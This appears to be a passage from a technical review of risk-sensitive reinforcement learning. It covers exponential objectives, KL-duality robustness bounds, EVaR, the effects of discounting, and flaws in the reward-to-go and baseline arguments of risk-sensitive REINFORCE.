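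For positive β, the duality gives an upper bound on the mean return in the test environment, J_β + ε/β, instead of a lower bound. Noorani and colleagues use it to bound the probability of high returns. Neither bound limits low returns, and maximising J_β raises the upper bound on the mean. At β = 0.01, for example, the objective prefers a 5% chance of 1000 to a certain 50. Noorani and colleagues write that a risk-seeking objective may reduce the variance of returns but does not guarantee it. If an agent trained with positive β turns out to be robust, something other than these bounds must explain it, such as the course of training.

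### Long episodes

The divergence in the guarantee compares whole episodes, and it accumulates from step to step. Since an episode's probability is a product, the policy's factors, which are the same in both environments, cancel in the ratio p̂(τ)/p(τ). If the distribution of starting states is also unchanged, what remains is

D(p̂‖p) = E_p̂[ Σₜ D(P̂(· | sₜ, aₜ) ‖ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where P̂ and P are the transition probabilities in the test and training environments. Noorani writes this as the number of steps times the average divergence per step.

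The growth does no harm if the return grows at the same rate. Suppose an episode consists of 100 independent plays of A and the failure rate rises from 10% to 15%. The divergence is 0.012 per play and 1.22 in total. At β = −0.2, the deduction is 6.1, which is still only 0.06 per play. The floor is therefore 753 − 6.1, or about 747, and the true mean is 850.

However, a discounted return stops growing while the divergence continues to accumulate. In Cart-Pole, where the reward is one per step, a discount factor of 0.99 limits the return to 100. A divergence of 0.01 per step adds up to 5 over 500 steps. At β = −0.1, the deduction ε/|β| is then 50, half of the largest possible return. Noorani also trained a Cart-Pole agent at β = −0.001, using an algorithm that learns to predict returns. At that β, the floor falls below zero for any total divergence above 0.1.

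### Deterministic dynamics

A more basic problem arises when the training environment's transitions are deterministic. In the usual Cart-Pole simulator, a given push in a given state always leads to the same next state. With a longer pole, that push almost always leads to a slightly different state. This transition has probability zero in training, so the KL divergence is infinite and the floor is minus infinity.

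Noorani and colleagues made this kind of change when they trained agents on one pole length and tested them on others, so their guarantee cannot explain how those agents performed.

The derivation also works with distributions of returns in place of distributions of episodes. Two environments can produce overlapping returns even when they have no episode in common, so the divergence between their return distributions may be finite. But calculating this divergence requires the returns from the test environment, and someone who has those can average them instead. The divergence is still infinite for a policy that always gets the maximum return in training and sometimes gets less in the test.

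Adding noise to the training environment can make the divergence finite. Suppose the simulator adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to one coordinate of the next state, and a changed parameter shifts that coordinate by m. The divergence for the step is then m²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.001 gives a divergence of 0.005 when σ is 0.01, but 0.5 when σ is 0.001.

Another option is to vary the parameter during training. If each training episode uses one of seven pole lengths, chosen with equal probability, then any episode is at least a seventh as likely under the training mixture as it is at any one of those lengths. The divergence of each length from the mixture is therefore at most log 7, or about 1.95. At β = −0.1, this means that the mean return at each of the seven lengths is at least J_β − 19.5, where J_β is calculated for the mixture. A length between two of the seven would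 again have an infinite divergence.

Control theorists encountered the same obstacle in continuous time. *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control* (Dupuis, James and Petersen, 2000) studies systems that combine a predictable drift with continuous random noise. An error in the assumed drift can have a finite divergence, but any error in the assumed size of the noise makes the divergence infinite, because a continuously observed path reveals the noise level exactly. The divergence must be finite for the bound to hold for a sufficiently broad class of costs. One remedy is to restrict the costs, but Dupuis, James and Petersen instead design the controller for a more general random process, so that a single exponential objective covers a family of noise levels.

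### Games against a disturbance

The link between exponential objectives and robustness is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. A one-step problem shows where it comes from. A controller wants to bring an object to position 0. It chooses a target position m, a random push w with mean 0 and variance σ² moves the object to m + w, and the reward is −(m + w)²/2. If w is normally distributed, β is negative and |β|σ² is below 1, then

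J_β = −m²/(2(1 − |β|σ²)) + log(1 − |β|σ²)/(2|β|).

The term with m² is also the value of a game without randomness, in which an opponent picks the push v and receives a penalty of v²/(2|β|σ²). This penalty is the KL divergence between a normal distribution and the same distribution shifted by v, divided by |β|. The remaining term does not depend on m, so the controller should choose m as if it were playing the game. At |β|σ² = 0.5, being off target lowers J_β by twice as much as it lowers the average objective. Once |β|σ² reaches 1, the penalty no longer limits the size of the push, and J_β is minus infinity for every m.

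*Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) established the equivalence for linear systems with normally distributed noise and quadratic costs. One of the exponential objectives corresponds to a game against an opponent and the other to a game with a cooperating partner. The optimal controllers are linear, as in the ordinary problem, but they depend on the size of the noise. *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (Whittle, 1981) extended the theory to controllers that do not observe the full state. The optimal control is still linear and uses a modified version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements.

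For nonlinear systems, the random problem and the game are generally different. *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (James, Baras and Elliott, 1994) proved that the two converge as the noise shrinks, provided that |β| grows in inverse proportion to the noise variance. In the one-step problem, this keeps |β|σ² fixed while the term without m vanishes. When there is almost no noise, the random problem therefore approximates the game only if |β| is very large. An agent trained at a fixed β in a noiseless simulator does not get the game's robustness guarantee.

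Dupuis and colleagues used this connection to derive a stability guarantee. In one of their results, the cost is half the squared distance from a target state, and the true drift differs from the assumed one. The square of the drift error is at most C times the squared distance, plus a constant. If the long-run exponential cost is finite and C is below |β|σ², where σ² is the noise variance per unit of time, the average squared distance stays finite in the true system. Greater risk aversion thus allows larger modelling errors, until the exponential cost becomes infinite. *Robustness and risk-sensitive filtering*, by Boel, James and Petersen, similarly bounds the error in estimating a hidden state by a term for the assumed model plus a measure of that model's distance from the true one.

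### Worst-case transitions

The minimum in the duality covers all distributions of episodes, including some that no change to the environment could produce. If the policy chooses actions at random, for instance, the opponent can make its unlucky choices more frequent. The floor remains valid, but J_β is lower than it would be if the opponent could change only the environment. In Cart-Pole with deterministic transitions, the opponent can change only the starting state and the agent's random choices of action, so a negative β guards against unlucky starts and unlucky actions but not against a longer pole.

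Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, worked out what the opponent does to the transitions. For an undiscounted return, one can calculate J_β backwards from the end of the episode, applying the exponential formula at each step to the value of what follows. Using the duality at each step produces a game in which the opponent chooses new transition probabilities in every state. If the policy is deterministic and the rewards depend only on the state and action, then

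J_β = min over P̂ of E_P̂[ Σₜ rₜ + (1/|β|) Σₜ D(P̂(· | sₜ, aₜ) ‖ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)) ].

Maximising J_β is therefore the same as solving a robust decision problem with a charge for changing the transitions. Planning for the worst case can be very hard in general, but this version needs only the usual backward calculation. (Osogami minimises costs with a positive parameter γ and prints the charge as γ times the divergence. It should be the divergence divided by γ, since changes have to become unaffordable as γ goes to zero and the objective approaches the mean.)

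The penalty on the opponent distinguishes this problem from the more common kind of robust planning, in which the opponent may pick any transition probabilities from a fixed set without penalty. Osogami showed that such sets correspond to other risk measures. For example, applying conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, at every step is equivalent to letting the opponent raise each transition probability by at most a fixed factor.

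Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extended the equivalence to discounted problems that run for ever. They call a decision problem "soft robust" if it has a charge in place of a fixed set. With KL divergence as the charge, the value of a policy satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + (γ/β) log Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′)) ],

where γ is again the discount factor and β is negative. The worst-case probability of moving to s′ is proportional to P(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′)), so the opponent tilts each transition towards states with low values. The formula takes an ordinary average over the agent's actions, which means that the agent's own randomness no longer counts as risk.

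This value differs from J_β of the discounted return because the recursion applies the same β at every step. It gives a smaller deduction for long episodes, since the divergence penalty is discounted along with the rewards. If the divergence is at most d in every state and for every action, the mean return in the test environment is at least V − γd/(|β|(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, d = 0.01 and β = −0.1, the deduction is 9.9 for any episode length, compared with 50 after 500 steps under the whole-episode bound. For a deterministic policy, V is never higher than J_β, which offsets some of the benefit of the smaller deduction.

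This version also has no effect when transitions are deterministic. When only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving r(s, a) + γV(s′), the ordinary formula for the average return. The usual Cart-Pole simulator is deterministic, so its soft-robust objective is identical to the ordinary one at every β.

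## Choosing the risk parameter and how risk is counted over time

In the guaranteed mean return J_β − ε/|β|, a β close to zero makes the deduction ε/|β| large, while a very negative β makes J_β itself low. Someone who can say how large a change the agent should withstand can therefore look for the β that balances these two effects. Discounting complicates the choice, because a single β then implies different attitudes to risk at different times.

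### The units of β

The exponent βR has to be a pure number, so β has units of one over reward. If rewards are in euros and someone converts them to cents, β must be divided by 100 to keep the same attitude to risk. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, prove the general rule, which in the notation used here is

J_β(cR) = c J_cβ(R) for any c > 0.

Multiplying every reward by 10 at a fixed β thus has the same effect on the ranking of policies as multiplying β by 10. With rewards 10 times larger, the switching point between policies A and B would move from −0.151 to −0.0151. Code that rescales rewards before training also changes the meaning of β. Marthe and colleagues divide the shop's profits by 40 in their stock problem, so a β of −1 is equivalent to a β of −0.025 on the original profits.

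A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the returns. The product of β and the range W of possible returns has no units and can be compared across tasks. This product is −2 for policy A at β = −0.2. In Cart-Pole with a discount factor of 0.99, where returns lie between 0 and 100, a product of −2 requires β = −0.02.

Even this comparison can be misleading when episodes differ in length. In an episode of 100 independent plays, the range of returns is 100 times as large as for one play, but the preference between A and B still switches at −0.151. When an episode has many nearly independent decisions, the range of returns from one decision is a better basis for comparison.

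### From a perturbation budget to β

Let the budget ε be the largest KL divergence between test and training episodes that the agent should withstand. For a given policy, the user computes J_β − ε/|β| for a range of negative β and keeps the β that maximizes it. This calculation needs only the returns from training episodes.

The maximum floor equals the worst mean return within the budget. By the duality, J_β is the mean return under the tilted distribution plus 1/|β| times that distribution's divergence from the training distribution. At the β where this divergence is ε, subtracting ε/|β| from J_β leaves the tilted mean. The tilted distribution is within the budget, so no valid floor can exceed its mean. The procedure gives the following results for policy A.

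| Budget ε | Best β | Failure rate in the worst case | Worst mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.042 | 14.5% | 8.55 |
| 0.1 | −0.113 | 25.7% | 7.43 |
| 0.5 | −0.218 | 49.5% | 5.05 |
| 1 | −0.299 | 68.9% | 3.11 |

Once ε reaches log 10 (about 2.30), the budget allows a test environment where A always fails. The worst mean is then 0, and the floor approaches 0 only as β goes to minus infinity.

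Two formulas help start the search for the best β. If returns are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the best β is about −√(2ε)/σ. For A and ε = 0.1, this gives −0.149, which is somewhat too far from zero because A's returns are skewed. For any distribution of returns, the best β is at least √(8ε)/W away from zero, which is 0.089 for A.

However, the procedure only works if the budget is finite. In a deterministic simulator, lengthening the pole makes the divergence infinite, so the procedure can't be used to choose β. The user can instead tune β by comparing agents in a few altered environments, and keep other altered environments for the final test.

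### Choosing β and the policy together

A β chosen for one policy may not be right for training. At β = −0.113, A's J_β of 8.31 is higher than B's, so training at this β would produce A. But B returns 8 in any environment within a finite budget, which is more than A's worst mean of 7.43. B is the better choice for any budget above 0.044.

The search must therefore cover policies as well as values of β. For each β, Hau and colleagues find the policy with the highest J_β, then keep the pair of β and policy with the highest J_β − ε/|β|. With A and B and a budget of 0.1, this quantity rises to 7.43 as β falls to −0.113, drops to 7.34 at the switching point, and then rises towards 8. A search that started near zero and stopped at the first peak would choose A.

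Hau and colleagues use a grid for this reason. They space the values of β so that the deduction ε/|β| grows by a fixed amount δ from one to the next. They prove that the resulting policy is within δ of the best if the planner finds the exact optimum for each β. If δ is 1% of W, the grid needs 12 finite values of β for ε = 0.1 and 76 for ε = 4.6. A learning agent needs a full training run for each value, so a user might train at only a few. The user can still consider all β when calculating each finished policy's worst mean, since the calculation needs only the policy's returns.

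### Entropic value at risk

The maximum over β is also a known risk measure, the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012. For a tail fraction η between 0 and 1,

EVaR_η = sup over β < 0 of { J_β − log(1/η)/|β| }.

The worst mean return within a budget ε is therefore the EVaR with tail fraction η = exp(−ε). A budget of 0.1 corresponds to a tail fraction of 90%, and a budget of 3.0 to one of 5%. By the Chernoff bound, the probability of a return at or below EVaR_η is at most η.

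EVaR avoids the problem of units because η has none, and multiplying all returns by 10 multiplies EVaR by 10. EVaR is also easier to compare with CVaR, the average over the worst fraction η of episodes. At the same η, EVaR is never higher than CVaR but can be much lower. For policy A and η = 20%, CVaR is 5 and EVaR is 1.35. CVaR corresponds to an opponent who can make any outcome at most five times as likely, which raises the failure rate from 10% to 50%. EVaR corresponds to an opponent with a KL budget of log 5, who can raise it to 86%.

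If CVaR is the real aim, Marthe and colleagues suggest computing the optimal policies for all β and evaluating the CVaR of each one directly, so the user doesn't have to interpret β. In their stock problem, the best of these policies had a CVaR of 32.54 at the 5% level, only slightly higher than the 32.28 for the policy with the highest EVaR and the 31.45 for the policy with the highest mean.

### Too much caution and too little

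Suppose an agent can stay put, for a return of 0, or set out for a goal. If it sets out, it reaches the goal with probability 0.95, for a return of 10, and otherwise breaks down, for a return of −10. Setting out has a mean return of 9, but when β is below −0.294, staying put has the higher J_β, so a perfectly trained agent never sets out for the goal. At β = −1.5, the agent would stay put even if only one trip in a million ended in a breakdown.

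An overcautious agent's returns typically vary little and have a low mean. If the mean is much lower than that of an agent trained at β = 0, and the worst few percent of returns are barely better, |β| is probably too large. Such caution can be correct if a breakdown is far worse than failing to arrive, but then the rewards should reflect that.

A large |β| also makes J_β harder to estimate. Policy A has a 12% chance of never failing in 20 episodes, and the estimate of J_β is then 10 at every β. The true value is 8.74 at β = −0.05 but 2.30 at β = −1, so the error is much larger at β = −1. Numerical overflow and underflow also limit how large |β| can be when the agent learns a value function.

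If |β| is too small, the agent behaves like a risk-neutral one. This is harmless unless someone reports the agent as risk-averse. Risk-neutral behavior may also be correct, because the same policy may be best for every β. One way to tell is to make β several times more negative and see whether the policy changes.

### Discounting weakens risk aversion over time

With a discount factor γ, the return is R = r₀ + γR₁, where R₁ is the discounted return from the next step onwards. If r₀ is fixed, the scaling rule gives

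J_β(R) = r₀ + γ J_γβ(R₁).

The agent applies a risk parameter of γβ to the return from the next step, and γᵗβ to the return from t steps ahead. At γ = 0.99, the parameter falls to 0.37β after 100 steps and to less than 0.01β after 500, so late in a long episode the agent is close to maximising its mean return.

Planning has to take this into account. With βₜ = γᵗβ, the optimal values satisfy

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + (1/βₜ) log Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βₜγVₜ₊₁(s′)) }.

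Because βₜ changes over time, the best action in a given state can depend on when the agent reaches it, even in a problem that runs forever. A stationary policy, under which the agent always acts the same way in the same state, may therefore be suboptimal. In ordinary discounted problems, some stationary policy is always optimal.

*Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives an example with an endless series of lotteries, each with a prize of 7. Before each lottery, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, play for free with a 50% chance, or receive 1 and accept a 20% chance. Each lottery takes two steps, γ is 0.95 and β is −1. The best policy takes the sure payment in the first four lotteries and pays for the better odds from the fifth onwards, when βₜ has shrunk to −0.66. Its J_β is about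 22.8, compared with 21.4 for always paying for the better odds, 15.6 for always taking the sure payment and 15.5 for always playing for free.

The agent's caution fades over time, which may not be what the user wants. A robot is as easy to break on its 500th step as on its first. If the discount factor is there only to make training easier, the fading caution is a side effect.

### Removing the discount, or adding a clock

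Setting γ to 1 removes the problem because β then stays constant over time. In an episode with a fixed number of steps, the best action can still depend on the time left, as it can when the agent maximises the mean return, so the policy should receive the time as an input.

Some tasks end at a random time instead. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that a stationary policy can maximise either the undiscounted exponential objective or EVaR if the decision process is transient, which roughly means that it eventually ends under every policy. They conclude that total reward may be preferable to discounted reward in many risk-averse applications.

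Without discounting, though, J_β can be minus infinity. Suppose each step costs 1 and the episode ends with probability 0.1 after each step. The mean return is −10, but long episodes are common enough that the average of exp(βR) is infinite for every β at or below about −0.105. If this holds for all policies, the objective cannot rank them. Discounting prevents this when the rewards are bounded, because the return is then bounded too.

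If the discount has to stay, the policy can depend on the time step. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. For β close enough to zero, it is stationary from the start. Hau and colleagues give an algorithm that relies on risk aversion fading over time. It plans backwards with the correct βₜ for the first T steps and uses the ordinary mean-maximising policy after that. The loss in J_β is at most |β|W²γ²ᵀ/8. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, β = −0.1 and T = 300, this is about 0.3, while returns can reach 100.

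### The best stationary policy

Many agents don't track time, so they learn a stationary policy whether or not that is optimal. The best stationary policy can be a reasonable compromise, and in the lottery example it falls only 1.4 short of the achievable 22.8. Training on whole episodes can search for this policy directly because it needs only each episode's return.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that using a stationary policy when the optimal policy is non-stationary also violates time consistency, the requirement that a policy optimal at the start remain optimal at every later decision. For example, an agent with βₜ = −0.66 after four lotteries has different preferences from one that starts afresh with β = −1.

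Discounting also creates a practical problem for methods that learn a value for each state. These methods need an equation linking a state's value to the values of the next states, but the exact equation links values at different risk parameters. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026) therefore use a substitute equation, proposed by Porteus in 1975, that keeps the risk parameter fixed at every step.

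### Recursive entropic risk

The substitute, a form of recursive entropic risk, applies the exponential objective at every step to the value of the next state. For a deterministic policy, V(s) = r(s, a) + γJ_β(V(s′)), which is also Zhang, Hu and Li's soft-robust value. Unlike J_β, V cannot be computed from the return distribution alone when γ is below 1.

A two-step example shows the difference. An agent waits for a prize of 40, which arrives two steps from now with probability 0.9. The discount factor is 0.5, so the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, as for policy A. In one version, the first transition determines whether the prize will arrive. In the other, the second transition does. Both versions use β = −0.1.

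- If chance decides early, the next state is worth 20 or 0. The recursion gives V = 0.5 × (−10) log(0.9 exp(−2) + 0.1) = 7.53.
- If chance decides late, the next state is worth 0.5 × (−10) log(0.9 exp(−4) + 0.1) = 10.75 for certain, so V = 0.5 × 10.75 = 5.38.

The two versions have the same return distribution, and J_β is 8.41 for both. An agent offered a guaranteed return of 7 instead would refuse it in the first version and accept it in the second.

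The value 7.53 is J_β of policy A at β = −0.2, and 5.38 is its J_β at −0.4. In general, if such a prize depends on chance in the t-th transition, the recursion adjusts for risk as J does with parameter β/γᵗ, which is about 2.7β at γ = 0.99 and t = 100. Under the recursive form, risk aversion therefore does not fade over time, and measured against the discounted return it is stronger for later events.

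The recursion treats every lottery as if it were the first, so at β = −1 it always takes the sure payment. This policy has a J_β of 15.6, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy. The lotteries are therefore a counterexample to a theorem stated by Thoppe and colleagues, that the recursion's best policy also maximises the discounted exponential objective among stationary policies.

Naskar and colleagues give the corrected relation between the two criteria, which can rank stationary policies differently. If rewards are never negative and every stationary policy eventually ends the episode, the optimal values of E[exp(βR)] under the two criteria differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is an upper limit on the mean episode length. This bound is reassuring only for short episodes. With γ = 0.99 and K = 50, it is 0.5, half the possible range of E[exp(βR)], which runs from 0 to 1.

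They also tested the recursive form on a grid where an agent walks beside a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 30, and the agent sometimes slips. At β = −0.0001, their simpler algorithm learned about the same short route as ordinary training. At β = −10, it learned a safer route farther from the cliff. The parameter has the intended effect, but the two settings are so far apart that the results give little indication of where the behaviour changes.

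Hau and colleagues compared constant and fading risk parameters on three planning problems with uncertain transition probabilities, judging each policy by its EVaR at a tail fraction of 1%. The two parameters scored the same on one problem and nearly the same on another (290 for the constant parameter and 294 for the fading one). On the third, a population-control task, the fading parameter scored −7020 and the constant one −8291, which was worse than the −7259 scored by a risk-neutral method.

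The recursive form always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and value-learning methods can use its equation directly. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* notes that this form discourages the agent, at every step, from entering high-risk states, which may suit safety-critical tasks or be overly conservative. The paper also shows that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ).

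The choice also affects how a user can check a trained agent. The user can estimate J_β, but not V, from a list of episode returns, because the list does not record when chance decided each outcome. An agent trained on the recursive form may score well on its own objective but poorly on J_β. Comparisons with other agents should therefore use a measure calculated from every agent's returns.

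## Training on whole episodes

To train an agent on the exponential objective, REINFORCE only needs to weight each episode differently. However, the reward-to-go and the baseline, two standard ways of reducing noise in REINFORCE, must be adapted. The exponential weights can also differ so much that one or two episodes determine an entire update.

### The gradient and the algorithm

The derivation for the mean return still works with (1/β) exp(βR) in place of R. The policy parameters θ affect how probable an episode is, but not the return of a given episode, so

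∇ (1/β) E[exp(βR)] = E[ (1/β) exp(βR) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

Dividing by E[exp(βR)] gives the gradient of J_β itself:

∇J_β = E[ (1/β) exp(β(R − J_β)) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

The two gradients differ only in length. The factor exp(β(R − J_β)) is the ratio of an episode's tilted probability to its actual probability, so an algorithm can estimate averages under the tilted distribution by weighting ordinary episodes by this factor.

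This gives risk-sensitive REINFORCE in its exact form:

1. Play one episode with the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Compute the return R of the whole episode.
3. Compute the weight w = (1/β) exp(βR).
4. Add up ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) over all steps of the episode.
5. Change θ by α·w times this sum, where α is the step size.
6. Discard the episode and start again with the new policy.

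Every action in an episode gets the same weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is also true of ordinary REINFORCE with the full return.

*Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) tested the gradient of J_β on a simulated investment problem with 30 assets, where assets with higher mean returns were also riskier. At β = −0.1, training optimized almost entirely for the highest mean return. More negative values, down to −10, gave narrower return distributions with lower means, as the theory predicts. Each episode was a single decision, so there were no earlier rewards to account for.

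### Why past rewards cannot be dropped

In ordinary REINFORCE, the reward-to-go can replace the full return without changing the average update. Siboni (2026) explains why in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*. Once the agent has reached step t, earlier rewards are fixed. The average of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) over the possible actions is zero, because their probabilities always sum to one. An earlier reward times this gradient therefore also averages zero. Since the return is a sum of rewards, the terms with earlier rewards can be dropped without affecting the others.

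With the exponential objective, the past multiplies the future:

exp(βR) = exp(β · past rewards) × exp(β · future rewards).

The past's contribution is still a fixed number at step t, but it is no longer a separate term that can be removed. It now multiplies a quantity whose average is generally not zero.

Noorani and colleagues nevertheless replace the full return with the reward-to-go in their version of the algorithm. They argue that past rewards are independent of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ), split the expectation into a product, and treat the factor for the past as a constant. The split also requires past rewards to be independent of future rewards, but both depend on the state at step t. The factor for the past also differs from step to step, so it cannot be factored out of the sum over steps. Noorani's dissertation uses the same update.

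A two-step task shows the consequences. In the first step, the agent has no choice and gets a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The next state is "low" after a reward of 0 and "high" after a reward of 10. At β = −0.2, the past reward contributes a factor of exp(0) = 1 in the low state and exp(−2) = 0.135 in the high state. The exact gradient therefore gives what happens in the low state about seven times as much weight as what happens in the high state, while the shortcut treats both states alike.

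Suppose the agent then chooses left or right, and its policy must use the same probabilities in both states. Left gives a reward of 2 in the low state and 0 in the high state. Right gives a reward of 0 in the low state and 3 in the high state.

| Action | Return via low state | Return via high state | Mean return | J_β of the full return | J_β of the second reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
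| Left | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.55 | 0.90 |
| Right | 0 | 13 | 6.5 | 3.11 | 1.28 |

Going left is clearly better under the exponential objective because it helps when the agent has earned nothing so far. The shortcut compares only the second rewards, so it trains the agent to go right, as ordinary training would. In this task, the shortcut removes the risk aversion that the user asked for.

### When the shortcut is harmless

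If the policy has separate parameters for each state, the agent can learn to go left in the low state and right in the high state. The shortcut then finds the right policy. Given the state, the past and the future are independent, so leaving out the past only multiplies each state's part of the gradient by a positive number. Every part still points in the right direction, although some states learn faster than others. This can even help, since the exact rule learns very slowly in states that the agent reaches only after high rewards. (If episodes have a fixed length, the time has to be part of the state.)

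This reasoning also requires an undiscounted return. With discounting, the exact risk parameter for the reward-to-go at step t is γᵗβ, but Noorani and colleagues use β at every step. Their update therefore treats each decision as if the episode were just beginning. In the endless series of lotteries from Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, an agent trained this way would always take the sure payment, which is much worse than the best stationary policy.

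Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, derive a correct step-by-step gradient for undiscounted returns. It uses only future rewards, but weights each state by its frequency under the tilted distribution, not by how often the agent visits it. Guin, Borkar and Bhatnagar (2025), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation*, find the same weighting for processes that run forever and warn that averaging samples from the ordinary simulation gives the wrong gradient.

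Noorani and colleagues' experiments meet neither condition for the shortcut to be harmless, because they used a discount factor of 0.99 and a small neural network shared by all states. Their results with risk-sensitive REINFORCE are therefore evidence about the shortcut, not direct evidence about the exponential objective.

The two rules can weight actions very differently in Cart-Pole. Suppose the pole falls after 100 steps and β is −0.1. The exact rule gives all 100 actions a weight of −0.018. Noorani and colleagues' rule, which includes an extra factor of γᵗ, gives the first action −0.018, the thirtieth from last −0.37 and the last −3.35, so it mostly discourages what the agent did just before the fall. This emphasis comes from the shortcut and is not part of J_β, though it seems a sensible way to learn balancing.

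### Does the exponential supply its own baseline?

Noorani and colleagues also claim that the exponential objective provides a "natural baseline", which would make a separate one unnecessary. They expand the weight as a series,

(1/β) exp(βR) = R + 1/β + βR²/2 + β²R³/6 + …,

and call everything except R the baseline, with the sign reversed. In the shortcut, R is the reward-to-go, but the argument is the same.

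A baseline must not depend on the sampled action once the state is known. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states the equivalent condition for language models: the baseline may depend on the prompt but must be conditionally independent of the sampled answer. The constant 1/β satisfies this condition, but the terms with R² and higher powers do not, because the return R depends on the action.

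The higher terms make the objective sensitive to risk, so they cannot all be part of a valid baseline. Removing a valid baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but removing these terms would leave only the gradient of the mean return, which can have the opposite sign. Suppose the agent picks policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise, where A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and B always returns 8. The gradient of the mean return with respect to p is 9 − 8 = 1, which moves training towards A. The gradient of (1/β) E[exp(βR)] at β = −0.2 is −0.10, which moves training towards B.

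The constant is a valid baseline but often a poor one. A good baseline is usually close to the mean return, but this one is fixed at −1/β. At β = −0.1 it is 10, which might suit an agent whose returns are around 10. At β = −0.001 it is 1000. In Cart-Pole with discounted returns between 0 and 100, all the weights then lie between −1000 and −905, so every episode makes its own actions less likely, with almost the same weight. The useful differences between episodes are small compared with the noise from this shared effect. For positive β, the baseline is negative, which makes the noise worse when returns are positive.

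As β goes to zero, the weight of a single episode in the gradient of J_β, (1/β) exp(β(R − J_β)), grows without bound because of the factor 1/β. Subtracting 1/β from the weight prevents this, because (exp(β(R − J_β)) − 1)/β tends to R − E[R]. Nass and colleagues show that the gradient of J_β tends to the ordinary gradient with the mean return as a baseline, and they conclude that the variance is automatically lower. This doesn't follow, because the limit concerns the average update, which is the same with or without a baseline.

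Noorani and colleagues offer experimental support from Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. Ordinary REINFORCE failed without a baseline and succeeded with one, while the exponential version succeeded without one at both β = −0.1 and β = 0.1. However, the constant baseline is 10 at β = −0.1 and −10 at β = 0.1, so it is unlikely to explain both successes. In Cart-Pole, adding a baseline to ordinary REINFORCE made no statistically significant difference. The changed relative weights of good and bad episodes and the shortcut's extra emphasis on certain steps are more likely explanations.

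### What the weights do during training

When β is negative and returns are positive, all the weights are negative, so training on any episode makes its actions less probable. The effect is strongest for episodes with low returns. At β = −0.1, the weight is −3.7 for a return of 10, −0.07 for a return of 50 and −0.0005 for a return of 100. Noorani's dissertation notes that very high rewards get exponentially small weights. The agent learns by suppressing the actions from bad episodes, and good actions become more probable because the probabilities must sum to one. In ordinary REINFORCE with positive returns, the best episodes cause the largest changes instead.

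An agent that already does well therefore barely changes. This protects a good policy from noisy updates, but it can also stop training too early. Part of the slowdown comes from dropping the logarithm. When returns are around 100 and β is −0.1, the gradient of (1/β) E[exp(βR)] is about 22,000 times smaller than the gradient of J_β. Noorani and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which partly compensates by adjusting step sizes to the recent size of the gradients, but does not change the relative weights of episodes within a batch.

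Adding a constant c to every return doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it multiplies every weight by exp(βc). With β = −0.1, a return of −100 gets a weight of about −220,000. A step size that works for a task with positive rewards may therefore fail completely when the same task uses penalties instead.

A negative β also discourages exploration. The return varies partly because the agent chooses actions at random, and J_β counts this variation as risk too. Nass and colleagues examined a toy problem in which the policy draws a number from a normal distribution and receives a penalty equal to the number's distance from zero. Risk-averse updates always narrowed the distribution, while risk-seeking ones could widen it. They warn that risk aversion may make training settle on a policy too early. Risk-seeking updates, however, can point away from the best policy if the objective gives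 uncertainty more weight than the mean return.

### Effective sample size

An algorithm can reduce noise by averaging the updates from a batch of N episodes. With exponential weights, however, a few episodes may contribute nearly everything. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², where wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ).

It equals N when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one episode has nearly all the weight. For example, ten episodes might have returns of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10.

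| β | Share of total weight, return of 2 | Share of total weight, return of 10 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 15.5% | 7.0% | 9.4 |
| −1 | 81.9% | 0.03% | 1.5 |

At β = −0.1, the batch of ten episodes is nearly as informative as ten equally weighted episodes, but at β = −1 it is only as informative as one or two.

For a large batch of N normally distributed returns with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is about N·exp(−β²σ²). It is at least half of N only if |β|σ is at most 0.83. The ten returns above have a standard deviation of 2.4. If they came from a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the formula would give an effective sample size of 9.5 at β = −0.1, close to the actual figure. At β = −1 it would give 0.04, so an effective sample size of 1 would require about 270 episodes. The figure of 1.5 is higher only because the effective sample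 size of an actual batch cannot be less than 1.

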